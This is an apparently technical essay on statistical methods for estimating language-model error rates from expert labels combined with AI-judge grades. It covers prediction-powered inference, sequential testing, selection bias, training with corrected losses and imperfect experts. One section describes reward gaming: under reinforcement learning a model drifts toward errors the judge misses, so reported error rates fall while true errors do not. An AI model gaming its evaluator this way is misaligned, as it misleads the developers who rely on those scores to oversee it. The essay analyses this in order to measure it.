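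Gao and colleagues' permutation test for comparing translation systems avoids the normal approximation, but it assumes a symmetry that fails if, for example, one system is slightly better on most texts and much worse on a few.

Another option is the bootstrap, which estimates the margin by resampling the data. Merad and colleagues recommend it below about 50 labels because they no longer trust the normal approximation there. Arawjo warns against most bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, because they were too narrow in nearly all his tests. Those tests compared standard intervals without a model judge, so they don't directly contradict the recommendation, but they are a good reason to check a bootstrap interval by simulation before relying on it.

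Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each system or condition. The minimum of 15 in his software is a judgment based partly on simulations, not a threshold at which the theory starts to hold. In those simulations, false positives were hardest to control with 15 labels.

### No disagreement in the sample

If the judge and the experts agree on every output in a sample of 30, both the correction term and its estimated variance are zero. PPI then returns the naive estimate, 26.0% ± 0.9 in the running example, as if the judge were perfect. But a judge that disagrees with the experts on 9.5% of outputs has a 5% chance of agreeing with them on all 30. If its errors all went in one direction, the estimate would be off by 9.5 percentage points.

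This failure is most likely with good judges. A judge that disagrees with the experts on 5% of outputs will match them on every output in a sample of 30 about 21% of the time, while one that disagrees on 13% will do so less than 2% of the time.

Arawjo's software had no protection against this when he published it. He suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the labeled set for each condition, one that only the judge calls wrong and one that only the expert calls wrong, and disclosing the addition. This keeps the correction term at zero but gives it a nonzero variance. With 30 real outputs and the two imaginary ones, the margin becomes 8.7 points, still much narrower than the roughly 16 points that the 30 labels would give without a judge.

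### Many labels from few prompts

The usual formulas assume that the labels are independent. Suppose the 200 labeled outputs are ten answers to each of 20 prompts. If a prompt is confusing, the model may get most of the ten answers wrong, and the judge may misjudge most of them in the same way. The tenth answer then adds much less information than the first.

With m outputs per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of r, the variance is larger than the usual formula reports by a factor of

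1 + (m − 1) × r

For PPI++, r is the correlation of what remains of the experts' grades after subtracting the weighted judge's grades. With ten outputs per prompt and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the true standard error is √3.7, or 1.9, times the reported one. The table shows how the same 200 labels perform with different numbers of prompts:

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Equivalent independent labels | True PPI++ margin (points) | Coverage if the developer ignores the grouping |
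|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 4.4 | 95% |
| 100 | 2 | 154 | 5.0 | 91% |
| 40 | 5 | 91 | 6.5 | 81% |
| 20 | 10 | 54 | 8.4 | 69% |

(The calculation assumes that the pool covers so many prompts that its own contribution is small.)

The best remedy is to label one output for each of 200 prompts. If the labels already exist, or if experts have to read a whole conversation to grade any part of it, the developer can average the grades within each prompt or conversation and treat each average as one data point. Merad and colleagues provide this method and a sampler that selects whole groups for labeling. Their rule of about 50 labels then applies to the number of groups, so 20 prompts are too few for a normal interval, however many outputs the experts grade.

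Whether grouping matters also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The factor applies when the 20 prompts represent all the prompts users might send. If the developer only wants the error rate on those 20, differences between prompts no longer add uncertainty, and extra labels on answers to the same prompt are as useful as any others.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the developer wants to show that the error rate is below 25%. They check the interval after every 20 labels and stop as soon as its upper end falls below 25%. If the true rate is exactly 25%, a single check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing success. With ten checks the chance is about 10%, because a run of unusually few errors can end the study before more labels correct it. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough usually does less harm, since the width depends only weakly on whether the result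 is favorable.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of labels in advance. A developer who plans to check the results five times can instead use a 99% interval each time. This keeps the chance that any of the five intervals misses the true value at or below 5%, but makes each one 31% wider than a 95% interval.

An anytime-valid interval remains valid however often the results are checked and whatever the reason for stopping. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the target. Gao and colleagues use such intervals, with a construction based on betting, in the method for adaptive human auditing described earlier.

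For each candidate error rate, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the candidate is wrong. In the simplest version, with expert labels alone, each label changes the gambler's wealth as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (candidate − expert's grade)]

The grade is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable", and the gambler must choose the stake before seeing the grade. With a candidate of 50% and a stake of 1, each acceptable output multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each wrong one by 0.5. If the true error rate is 50%, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at $1. This is true even if the gambler quits on reaching $20, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. But if only 3 of the first 16 outputs are wrong, the wealth is 1.5¹³ × 0.5³, or about $24, and the developer can rule out 50%. The interval contains every candidate whose gambler hasn't reached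 $20. The chance that it ever excludes the true error rate is at most 5%, however often the developer looks.

Gao and colleagues replace the expert's grade with the corrected contribution from active inference, which is the predicted grade plus the prediction's weighted error. Good predictions reduce the scatter in these contributions, so the method rejects wrong candidates sooner. It can keep learning from the labels because it fixes the prediction, the labeling probability and the stakes before the next grade arrives. The minimum labeling probability limits the size of each contribution so that no gambler's wealth turns negative. The method doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so its guarantee also holds with few labels.

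The freedom to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. In a simulation with 10,000 outputs and about 2,000 human labels, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide on average, compared with 3.4 points when the same method checked the results only once, at the end. Matching the narrower width would take about 2.5 times as many labels. The anytime-valid interval is useful when the answer may be clear early, or when nobody can say in advance how often they will check the results.

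Monitoring a deployed model is the clearest case of error from repeated testing. If a developer tests a fresh batch of outputs every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% after 20 weeks and 93% after a year. The software by Merad and colleagues computes a PPI++ estimate for each batch and raises an alarm only when an anytime-valid lower limit for the running average exceeds a threshold set in advance. It detects problems earlier when the batch estimates are more precise. Unlike the betting method, it needs enough labels in every batch for a normal approximation. The running average also responds slowly to sudden changes. If the error rate jumps to 40% after 20 weeks at 20%, the average is still only 24% five weeks later.

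### What to disclose

Most of these failures leave no trace in the final interval, so a reader can check for them only if the report gives the details. Arawjo's checklist for studies with human and AI graders covers the judge, the sampling, the human raters and the statistical method. With dates, grouping and stopping added, a report should state:

- when the model produced the outputs, how the developer chose those for expert labeling, with what probabilities, and how many never received a grade;
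- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, and whether the same judge graded both the expert sample and the pool;
- which data the developer used to build or tune the judge, and whether any of it is in the expert sample;
- who the experts were, how often they agreed with one another, and how the developer combined their grades;
- the size of the pool, the judge's average in it, and the squared correlation between judge and experts (for right-or-wrong grades, the four counts of agreement and disagreement are better, because they let a reader recompute the estimate);
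- the estimator, how it set the weight on the judge, the interval and the effective sample size;
- how many different prompts, users or conversations the labels come from, and whether the interval allows for the grouping;
- when the developer decided how many labels to collect, and how often anyone looked at the results before then.

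## Does the correction hold when its results are used to choose or train models?

A PPI estimate is right on average for a model that the developer fixed before the experts began grading. But developers often use these estimates to choose among several versions of a model, or use the judge's grades to train the model. Both uses favor models whose errors the estimate happens to understate, so the final model usually looks better than it is.

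### Picking the best of ten

Suppose ten models all have an error rate of 20%, and the developer estimates each rate independently with PPI++ and 200 expert labels. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard error of 2.2 points, but the lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The model with the lowest estimate therefore appears to have an error rate of about 16.6%, which is 3.4 points below its true rate. Its 95% interval misses the true rate 22% of the time, because it misses whenever at least one of the ten estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too low.

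A larger judged pool barely reduces the bias in the winner's score. The bias grows with the number of models compared. The winner looks 5.5 points too good among 100 equally good models and 7.1 points too good among 1,000. The bias is smaller if the estimates share some of their error, as they do when all the models answer the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, a 3.4-point bias falls to 2.4. If one model is far ahead of the rest, the bias almost disappears.

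*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this bias from regret, which is how much worse the chosen model is than the best one available. In the example, all ten models are equally good, so the regret is zero and only the reported error rate is wrong. A developer who only wants to pick a model can compare the PPI estimates as they are. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses similar unbiased estimates to decide which model to test next on a fixed budget.

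Choosing by the judge's raw average scores would avoid most of the noise but bring back the judge's bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if this bias differs between options, judge scores alone can fail to identify the best option, no matter how many scores are collected. Expert labels solve this only if the analysis accounts for how the developer chose which outputs the experts would label.

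*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much selection inflates the top scores on 14 public leaderboards. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

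### Fresh labels or wider intervals

The simplest remedy is to label another 200 of the winner's outputs and report only the new estimate. This estimate is unbiased and has the usual margin of 4.4 points, and the extra labels add 10% to the 2,000 the developer has already paid for. The judge's grades for the original pool can be reused, which leaves a bias of only about 0.04 points because they contribute little to the variance. Averaging the old and new estimates would bring back half of the original bias. Some of the bias would also return if the developer disliked the new result and tested the runner-up instead, since that is another round of selection.

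Without new labels, the developer can use intervals that are valid for all ten models at once, and therefore for whichever one wins. A 99.5% interval for each model is enough, because ten intervals that each have a 0.5% chance of missing the true value have at most a 5% chance that any of them misses. The margin rises from 4.4 points to 6.3. The winner's estimate is still too low on average, but the interval is wide enough to allow for that.

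Correcting for every candidate model is wasteful when only two or three had a realistic chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduced the zoom correction, which adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any dependence between the estimates. Its intervals are asymmetric, which suits an error that tends to go in one direction (*Infer-and-widen, or not?*, 2024).

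Xu and colleagues instead correct the estimate itself. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and ranked the models again. They measured how far each new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500, averaged this excess, and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. To check the correction across the benchmarks, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They did not test it on PPI estimates, which would also require resampling the expert labels.

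### A corrected loss for training

Training is a more extreme form of selection, because it searches through a vast number of possible models. It does so in small steps. At each one, the gradient shows how changing the model's parameters would change the loss, and the training program moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. The corrected loss for medians and regressions works here too, with the model's parameters in place of θ. Its gradient is

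corrected gradient = judge's gradient in the pool + (experts' gradient − judge's gradient, both in the expert sample)

The judge's gradient is the gradient of the loss when the judge's grades serve as the labels. Its long-run average cancels out of the corrected gradient, so the corrected gradient is right on average for any fixed parameters, under the same conditions as prediction-powered inference (PPI). The parameters must also not depend on the labels in the current batch, but they do once training reuses those labels.

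Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of loss in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, published the same year as PPI. The usual practice was to mix true labels and model labels as if they were equally good. In the running example, mixing 200 expert labels with 10,000 judge labels gives an error rate of 25.9%, so almost all the bias remains. The corrected loss beat the mixture in tests on image classification and on object detection for self-driving cars.

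*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with the corrected loss amounts to training on corrected labels, much like those in design-based supervised learning. In the running example, each expert label stands for 51 outputs, so an error the judge missed gets the label 51 instead of 1, and a false alarm gets −50 instead of 0. Because these labels are so large, the 26 outputs on which the judge and the expert disagree dominate the training.

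The formula implies that a large model could memorize those 26 outputs. With the usual loss for right-or-wrong predictions, it could then lower the corrected loss without limit while learning nothing about other outputs. A developer can hold back some expert labels to detect this, and stop training when the loss on them no longer falls.

### Results with fixed training data

Pham and colleagues applied the corrected loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the preferred output in each of many pairs. They trained image generators on 1,250 pairs labeled by people and 3,750 labeled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as input. About 20 raters then compared around 800 pairs of new images. Excluding ties, the raters chose the corrected model's image over one from a model trained on the same mix of labels without the correction 54.1% of the time (95% interval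 50.4% to 57.7%). A model trained on 5,000 human labels beat the corrected one by a similar margin. This is good evidence that the correction helps, because people both supplied the labels used for the correction and judged the resulting images, but the gain was small.

An unbiased gradient can also be very noisy. As with PPI estimates, more judge grades generally can't remove the noise that comes from having few expert labels (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, *ABC-Align*, 2026). *PPI-SVRG* (2026) combines PPI with another technique for reducing noise and finds an error floor that depends on the quality of the predictions.

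Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias. With B for the judge's bias and V for the variance of the best unbiased estimate, the best weight on the expert correction for a very large pool is

B² / (B² + V)

If the judge's bias in the running example is exactly 3 points, the weight for the error rate is 0.65. The estimate keeps about 1.1 points of that bias, but its typical error falls from 2.2 points to 1.8. That can be worthwhile in training, where the aim is a better model, but not for a reported error rate, which needs a valid interval.

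They tested this on reward models, keeping 1% of the human preferences and simulating a judge by flipping 20% of the rest at random. Their method predicted held-out preferences with 77% accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025), which keeps the gradient unbiased and tunes the judge's weight during training, reached 70%, and training on the human labels alone reached 64%. Random flips are an easy case because they favor no particular kind of answer. With real models as judges and 5% of the labels, the new method still led by 3 to 7 points. But it also gained 5 points from an untrained judge that agreed with people half the time. That judge has no information about preferences, so part of the advantage must come from something else.

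### When the model learns to fool the judge

All of these experiments used a fixed set of training outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The outputs gradually become less like those the experts graded. They also shift toward errors the judge misses, because those errors earn the same reward as correct answers.

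Suppose the developer trains the model in the running example against its judge. Afterward, 20% of outputs are still wrong, but the judge now misses errors in 15% of all outputs and catches them in only 5%. It still wrongly flags another 8%, so it reports 13%. The old labels then give these estimates:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 5% + 8% | 13% |
| Plain PPI, old correction | 13% − 3% | 10% |
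| PPI++, old labels | 20% + 0.58 × (13% − 23%) | 14% |
| Rogan-Gladen, old sensitivity and specificity | (13% − 10%) / 0.65 | 5% |
| True rate | | 20% |

Plain PPI still subtracts 3 points when it should now add 7, so it reports half the true error rate. This makes it look as if training halved the errors, when it only replaced errors the judge catches with errors it misses. Rogan-Gladen, which handled a change in the error rate well, does worst here because the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 75% to 25%.

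Training has also made the judge less useful. Its squared correlation with the experts falls from 0.38 to 0.03, so combining its grades with 200 new expert labels gives an estimate about as precise as 206 expert labels would give alone, down from 320. These numbers are invented, but the effect is well known in reinforcement learning as overoptimization, where a reward model's scores keep rising while people's opinion of the outputs stays the same or gets worse.

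### Reweighting old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that a reward model trained on the original outputs is generally no longer the best available one after the first update, even with unlimited labels. The paper's method reuses the old labels but weights each pair of outputs by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the original model was. In the example, each of the 10 missed errors among the 200 old outputs would have to count three times, and each of the 30 caught errors would have to count one third. Weighting cannot reveal a kind of error that appears in none of the 200 outputs.

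The weights can also vary enormously, which makes the result very noisy. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised them to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, so that even a weight of a million becomes about 1.01. On a summarization task, with a larger reward model in place of people, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. The weights may explain little of this gain, because the method also changes a penalty used in training. Standard training penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, while their method penalizes it for moving away from where it was at the latest stage. In a single-run comparison, this change alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

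In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine reweighting with a PPI-style correction. At each step, the judge compares fresh outputs from the current model with reference outputs, and the method subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias, computed from the old labels after reweighting them toward the current model. In the experiments, they kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.25, and a wider range gave worse results. For summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human labelers. The correction raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku was also the final judge, but the win rate fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%, when GPT-6 Luna was the judge. A simpler version that trained on fixed outputs improved under both judges.

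(*Doubly robust* has a different meaning in Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method tolerates an error in either the model of human preferences or the reference model, and it does not use expert labels to correct a judge.)

### How often to relabel

The safer remedy is to have experts grade the model's current outputs during training. Suppose training takes 100 rounds, the developer can afford 1,000 labels, and the true correction moves steadily from 3 points to −7. If the judge's disagreement with the experts stayed at 13%, plain PPI would give:

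| When experts label | Labels behind each correction | Standard error (points) | Error from outdated labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0, rising to 10 |
| 200 every 20 rounds | 200 | 2.5 | 0, rising to 2 before each new batch |
| 10 every round, using only the latest 10 | 10 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 10 every round, using the latest 200 | 200 | 2.5 | About 1 |

For reporting the error rate during training, labeling at intervals and keeping a running set of 200 labels work about equally well, but the latest ten labels alone are far too few. The noise from using only those ten matters less for training itself, because errors from fresh labels partly cancel from round to round. Over 20 rounds, the accumulated noise is about the same as from one batch of 200, and the correction is never out of date. However, each step is much noisier, so the steps have to be small,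 and experts must be available throughout. In the worked case, disagreement rises to 23% by the end, which would increase all the standard errors by about a third.

This comparison comes from the variance formula and an assumed steady drift, not from an experiment. In the closest test, Frankel and colleagues trained a small model on school math problems. At every step the model wrote new answers, and both sources scored the answers to the labeled problems. With 5% of problems labeled, their method reached 72.1% accuracy, 1.5 to 2 points above the unbiased version. But an automatic answer check replaced the experts, so new labels cost almost nothing.

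Fresh labels don't remove all the uncertainty from earlier rounds. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) study models that influence the data they later learn from. A random error in one round changes the model, which changes the next round's data. If a fraction c of each error carries over, the variance settles at 1/(1 − c²) times that of a single round. With c = 0.8, a 95% interval based only on the latest round would contain the value that training is approaching 76% of the time. In their experiments, including one with a system that learns which language model should answer each question, coverage also fell well below the intended level when the analysis ignored earlier errors. They extend PPI to this setting, with a new weight on the predictions in each round.

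If the developer only wants the finished model's error rate, they don't need to trace these errors. The model is fixed once training stops, so a new random sample of its outputs, graded by the experts and the judge, again gives a valid PPI estimate.

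## What if the experts are wrong?

PPI and its relatives treat every expert grade as correct. If the outputs that experts grade are chosen at random, the estimates center on the error rate the same experts would report if they graded every output under the same instructions. That rate may differ from the share of outputs that are actually wrong, and a larger sample or a better judge model won't remove the difference.

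### Judgments and facts

For some targets, there is no gap between the judgment and the truth, because the judgment is what the developer wants to measure. A chatbot's win rate measures which answers people prefer, and no further fact could show that they prefer others. Similarly, whether a reply breaks a company's content policy depends on how the people responsible for the policy interpret it. They can misread a reply or grade it carelessly, but the correct label is the one they would choose with more care.

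Other targets are matters of fact. A proof is either valid or invalid, and a program can have a security flaw that no reviewer notices. For these targets, expert errors that don't cancel out carry over fully into the estimate. Many evaluations involve both fact and judgment. For example, a summary's accuracy is a matter of fact, but the quality of its writing is a matter of judgment, so it helps to have experts grade the two separately.

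### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Suppose 25% of the outputs in the running example are truly wrong. The experts catch 80% of those and wrongly fault 2% of the sound ones. If they graded everything, they would report

25% × 0.80 + 75% × 0.02 = 21.5%

The PPI++ interval of 21.7% ± 4.4 includes the true 25% only because it is so wide. If the developer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain 21.5% and about two thirds would contain 25%. With twenty times the data (4,000 expert labels and 200,000 judge grades), the margin shrinks to about 1 point and the interval almost never contains 25%, because the extra data narrows the interval without correcting the experts' bias. The naive estimate fails in the same way because of the judge's bias.

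The size and direction of the bias depend on how good the model is:

| Truly wrong | Experts would report |
|---|---|
| 25% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 2.8% |

Expert mistakes make a weak model look better than it is, because experts miss many of its errors. They make a strong model look worse, because it has few real errors to miss and many correct outputs that experts can reject by mistake. When the true error rate is 1%, about 70% of the outputs experts reject are fine.

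Comparisons between models are more reliable. If the experts are equally accurate on both models, the measured difference in error rates is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 times the true difference, so the ranking stays the same. But suppose model A is wrong 20% of the time and model B 25%, and B's mistakes are subtler, so experts catch only 60% of them instead of 80%. The experts would then report error rates of 17.6% for A and 16.5% for B, which puts the worse model ahead.

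### A judge that is better than the experts

Now suppose the judge never makes a mistake. Among 200 typical outputs, it flags exactly the 50 that are wrong. The experts flag 40 of those and 3 correct ones. All 13 disagreements are the experts' mistakes, but PPI counts them as 10 false alarms and 3 missed errors by the judge. It subtracts 3.5 points from the judge's correct error estimate of 25% and returns 21.5%.

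A better judge also narrows the interval around the wrong number. With 200 expert labels and a pool of 10,000, the results would be:

| Method | Margin (points) | Intervals that contain the true 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 5.7 | 77% |
| PPI++, original judge | 4.5 | 67% |
| PPI++, perfect judge | 3.3 | 45% |

The perfect judge has a squared correlation of 0.68 with the experts. A judge that reproduced all of their mistakes would have a squared correlation of 1, so a developer who picks the judge that saves the most labels would choose it over the perfect one. Fine-tuning a judge on expert labels can also teach it the experts' mistakes if those mistakes follow a pattern.

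The grades alone don't show which side is wrong. The counts would be the same if the experts were perfect and the judge had made those 13 mistakes. Someone has to look at the outputs again to find out.

### What second looks have found

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have solved just under 90% of them. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the researchers then gave Astra the human solutions and asked it to work out where it had gone wrong. In several cases, Astra instead pointed to subtle errors in the human solutions. The specialists rechecked their work and found the errors, and Astra's final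 score was 49 out of 50.

Astra's measured error rate fell from more than 10% to 2% because the answer key changed. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were faulty, but if the first score was 88%, five of the 50 were. Andreas Karch, a physicist who wrote one of them, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day.

Chandra and colleagues re-examined only the answers that differed, which works better for these problems than it would for the running example. The answers are numbers that are very hard to guess, so a specialist and a model who reach the same one independently are probably both right. Some of the specialists had used AI tools, however, which makes their answers less independent of the model's. In the running example, two graders choose between "wrong" and "acceptable", so they can easily make the same mistake.

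Older benchmarks have similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six of them. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were in the questions or reference answers, 95 were in the automatic grading, and only 19 were the model's own. The 194 include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong reference answers. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so these figures don't show how common faulty questions are overall.

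CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory problems written by specialists, gives a better idea because the choice of questions to audit didn't depend on the model's answers. After the auditors repaired 29 questions and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. The auditors could see the models' answers, which may have influenced some of their decisions. Ansari and colleagues also cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written benchmark, in which the research organization FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

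These are unusually hard questions, and experts who grade everyday outputs may well make fewer mistakes. But developers probably need expert labels most for difficult work that few people can check.

### More than one defensible grade

Experts can also disagree without anyone being wrong. In a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, human reviewers rarely made the same criticisms of a scientific paper, but different criticisms can all be valid.

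*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) studies tasks in which many items have more than one correct rating. It finds that how developers ask for ratings, combine them and measure agreement affects which judge they select and what they conclude about the model it grades.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are clearly wrong, 70 are clearly acceptable, and 20 could reasonably get either grade. If the experts must give each output one grade, the error rate could be anything from 10% to 30%, depending on how they grade those 20. The margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, because it accounts only for the chance involved in which outputs were sampled.

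The choice of judge can go wrong too. Suppose the experts accept 16 of the 20 arguable outputs. A strict judge grades all 80 clear cases correctly and rejects all the arguable ones, so it disagrees with the experts 16 times without making a mistake. A lenient judge accepts all the arguable outputs but gets 8 clear cases wrong. It disagrees with the experts only 12 times, so it looks better than the strict judge.

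One solution is to let experts mark every grade they consider defensible. The developer can then report, for example, that 10% of outputs are wrong on every reasonable reading and 30% are wrong on at least one. Both rates are averages of yes-or-no answers, so PPI can estimate them, provided the judge answers the same two questions.

### Adjudicating some of the labels

When an item has one correct grade but ordinary experts often miss it, a slower review can correct them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* describes a method in which a judge or other classifier grades everything, human coders grade a random sample, and adjudicators decide the correct grades for a random subset of that sample. The method applies the weighted correction for missing grades twice. It first uses the adjudicators' decisions to correct the coders' grades, then uses those corrected grades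 to correct the judge's.

In the running example, the experts would call about 43 of 200 outputs wrong. Suppose adjudicators review 20 of those and 40 of the 157 that the experts accepted. On average, they find that 93% of the first group and 6.4% of the second are truly wrong:

21.5% × 0.93 + 78.5% × 0.064 = 25.0%

The bias is gone, but the margin grows from 4.5 points to about 7.5. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the accepted outputs, because a sample of 40 contains only two or three missed errors.

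Many projects send adjudicators only the items on which two coders disagree, so when both coders make the same mistake, it goes uncorrected. The three-level method therefore requires that every item the coders graded have a known, nonzero chance of review, including those on which they agree.

Having adjudicators review some of the coders' grades makes the interval trustworthy, but when they review few items, it can make the estimate itself less accurate. The paper's simulations used 50,000 items, about 5,000 of them graded by two coders. In the scenario meant to be realistic, adjudicators reviewed about a quarter of those 5,000. When the analysis treated the coders' majority vote as the truth, its 95% intervals for a simple rate contained the true value 57% of the time, compared with 95% for the three-level method. The typical errors of the two estimates were almost the same, at 1.6 and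 1.7 percentage points. In the hardest scenario, where adjudicators reviewed only a tenth of the coded items, the majority-vote estimate was closer to the truth on average (2.3 points off, compared with 3.4), even though its intervals contained the true value only 43% of the time.

All of this assumes that the adjudicators are right. If they share a bias, the estimate inherits it.

### Estimating accuracy without a correct standard

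Medical researchers often have no perfect test to judge other tests against. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined reference standard. They also warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because that assumption biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

Latent-class models treat the truth as unknown and infer it, along with each test's accuracy, from how often the tests agree. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can be enough if researchers use both on two populations with different rates of disease. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, which gives three independent proportions per population and six in all, as many as there are unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates).

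A developer could use the expert and the judge as the two tests, and outputs from two subject areas as the populations. The method would then assume that each grader is equally accurate in both areas, which is doubtful if one area is harder. It would also assume that the graders' errors are independent, so the judge must be no more likely to miss a wrong output that the expert missed than one that the expert caught.

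The second assumption matters most, as a simplified case shows. Suppose neither grader ever faults a sound output. One population is then enough, and the estimated error rate is

(share the expert flags × share the judge flags) / share both flag

Let 25% of outputs be wrong, and let each grader catch 80% of them, so that each flags 20% of all outputs. The estimate depends on how much their catches overlap:

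| Wrong outputs that both catch | Share both flag | Estimated error rate | Estimated share of errors experts catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (independent errors) | 16% | 25.0% | 80% |
| 70% | 17.5% | 22.9% | 87.5% |
| 76% | 19% | 21.1% | 95% |
| 80% (same errors missed) | 20% | 20.0% | 100% |

When the expert and the judge miss the same errors, their agreement raises the model's estimates of how accurate both are. In the last row, the model estimates that the experts are perfect.

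*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why medical tests often share errors. They may measure the same substance, or they may all be less sensitive to mild disease. Similarly, in grading, a judge trained on human writing may have learned the same misconceptions as the experts, and subtle errors are harder for everyone to spot. Adding more AI judges may not help much, because they share many errors with one another.

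Newer models allow for shared errors, but researchers have to know where to expect them. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that it is often unclear whether such dependence exists, and whether it affects sick people, healthy people or both. With two graders and two populations, the model without dependence already needs all six proportions, so estimating the dependence as well requires more graders, more populations or outside knowledge. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) offers a different method that combines several imperfect human labels. This method also relies on assumptions that the study design can't guarantee, but the paper suggests ways to check them.

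### Putting a limit on expert error

A developer who can't measure the experts' accuracy may still be able to say how bad it could be. If experts miss at most 20% of wrong outputs and fault at most 2% of sound ones, a reported rate of 21.5% is compatible with true rates between

(21.5% − 2%) / (1 − 0.02) = 19.9% and 21.5% / (1 − 0.20) = 26.9%

Sampling error widens this range. It runs from about 15% to 33% with 200 labels, and from 18.9% to 28.1% with the large sample, which has a margin of 1 point. More labels can't make it narrower than 19.9% to 26.9%.

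The range is only as believable as the limits set on expert mistakes. If experts might miss 40% of errors, the upper end rises from 26.9% to 35.8%. Even strict limits may not be very informative for a very good model. For example, if experts call 2% of outputs wrong and might fault up to 2% of sound ones, the true error rate could be zero.

### Outcomes that can be checked

For some facts, the developer can replace the expert's opinion with an outcome. They can check a formal proof with software, run tests on a program, or compare a forecast with what happened. The estimators work the same way with these outcomes.

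People still decide what to check, and they can get that wrong. A test suite finds only the kinds of flaw that someone wrote a test for. A proof checker confirms the theorem as stated in its formal language, which may not be the theorem the author intended. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers partly so that no AI judge would have to compare formulas. They later found that two prompts didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

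Outcomes may also be available for only some outputs. If a developer can formally check short proofs but not long ones, the result applies only to the short ones.

### Should experts have the last word?

The physics specialists changed their answers after finding the errors in their own calculations, so the final standard was still work that people could check. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, goes a little beyond this evidence in seeing the result as a reversal of roles, in which the AI's answers became the standard for testing the experts. Without web access, Astra also failed on three more problems. It wrongly dismissed two of them as impossible to solve, so an evaluator who always sided with it would have thrown out two sound questions.

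Experts can be worth keeping as a check even when the judge is more accurate on average, because the two make partly different mistakes. After a developer trains a model against the judge, for instance, independent expert grades may be the only way to find errors the judge misses. Experts who change their grades whenever the judge disagrees are no longer independent. Reviewing only the disagreements also biases the result, since any grade that changes can only move toward the judge's. A fairer review would also include a random sample of outputs on which the two agreed, and would hide the source of each grade.

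The argument against giving experts the last word gets stronger as models improve. When only 1% of outputs are truly wrong, most of the outputs that experts reject in the example are correct. A developer who trained on those labels would be penalizing good answers. Ansari and colleagues see the same danger in optimizing for flawed benchmarks. On matters of fact, an expert's grade should therefore be open to appeal, and the appeal should be decided by a calculation, test or argument that someone else can verify. Until that review is done, "the share of outputs that experts call wrong" is a more accurate name for the result than "the error rate".
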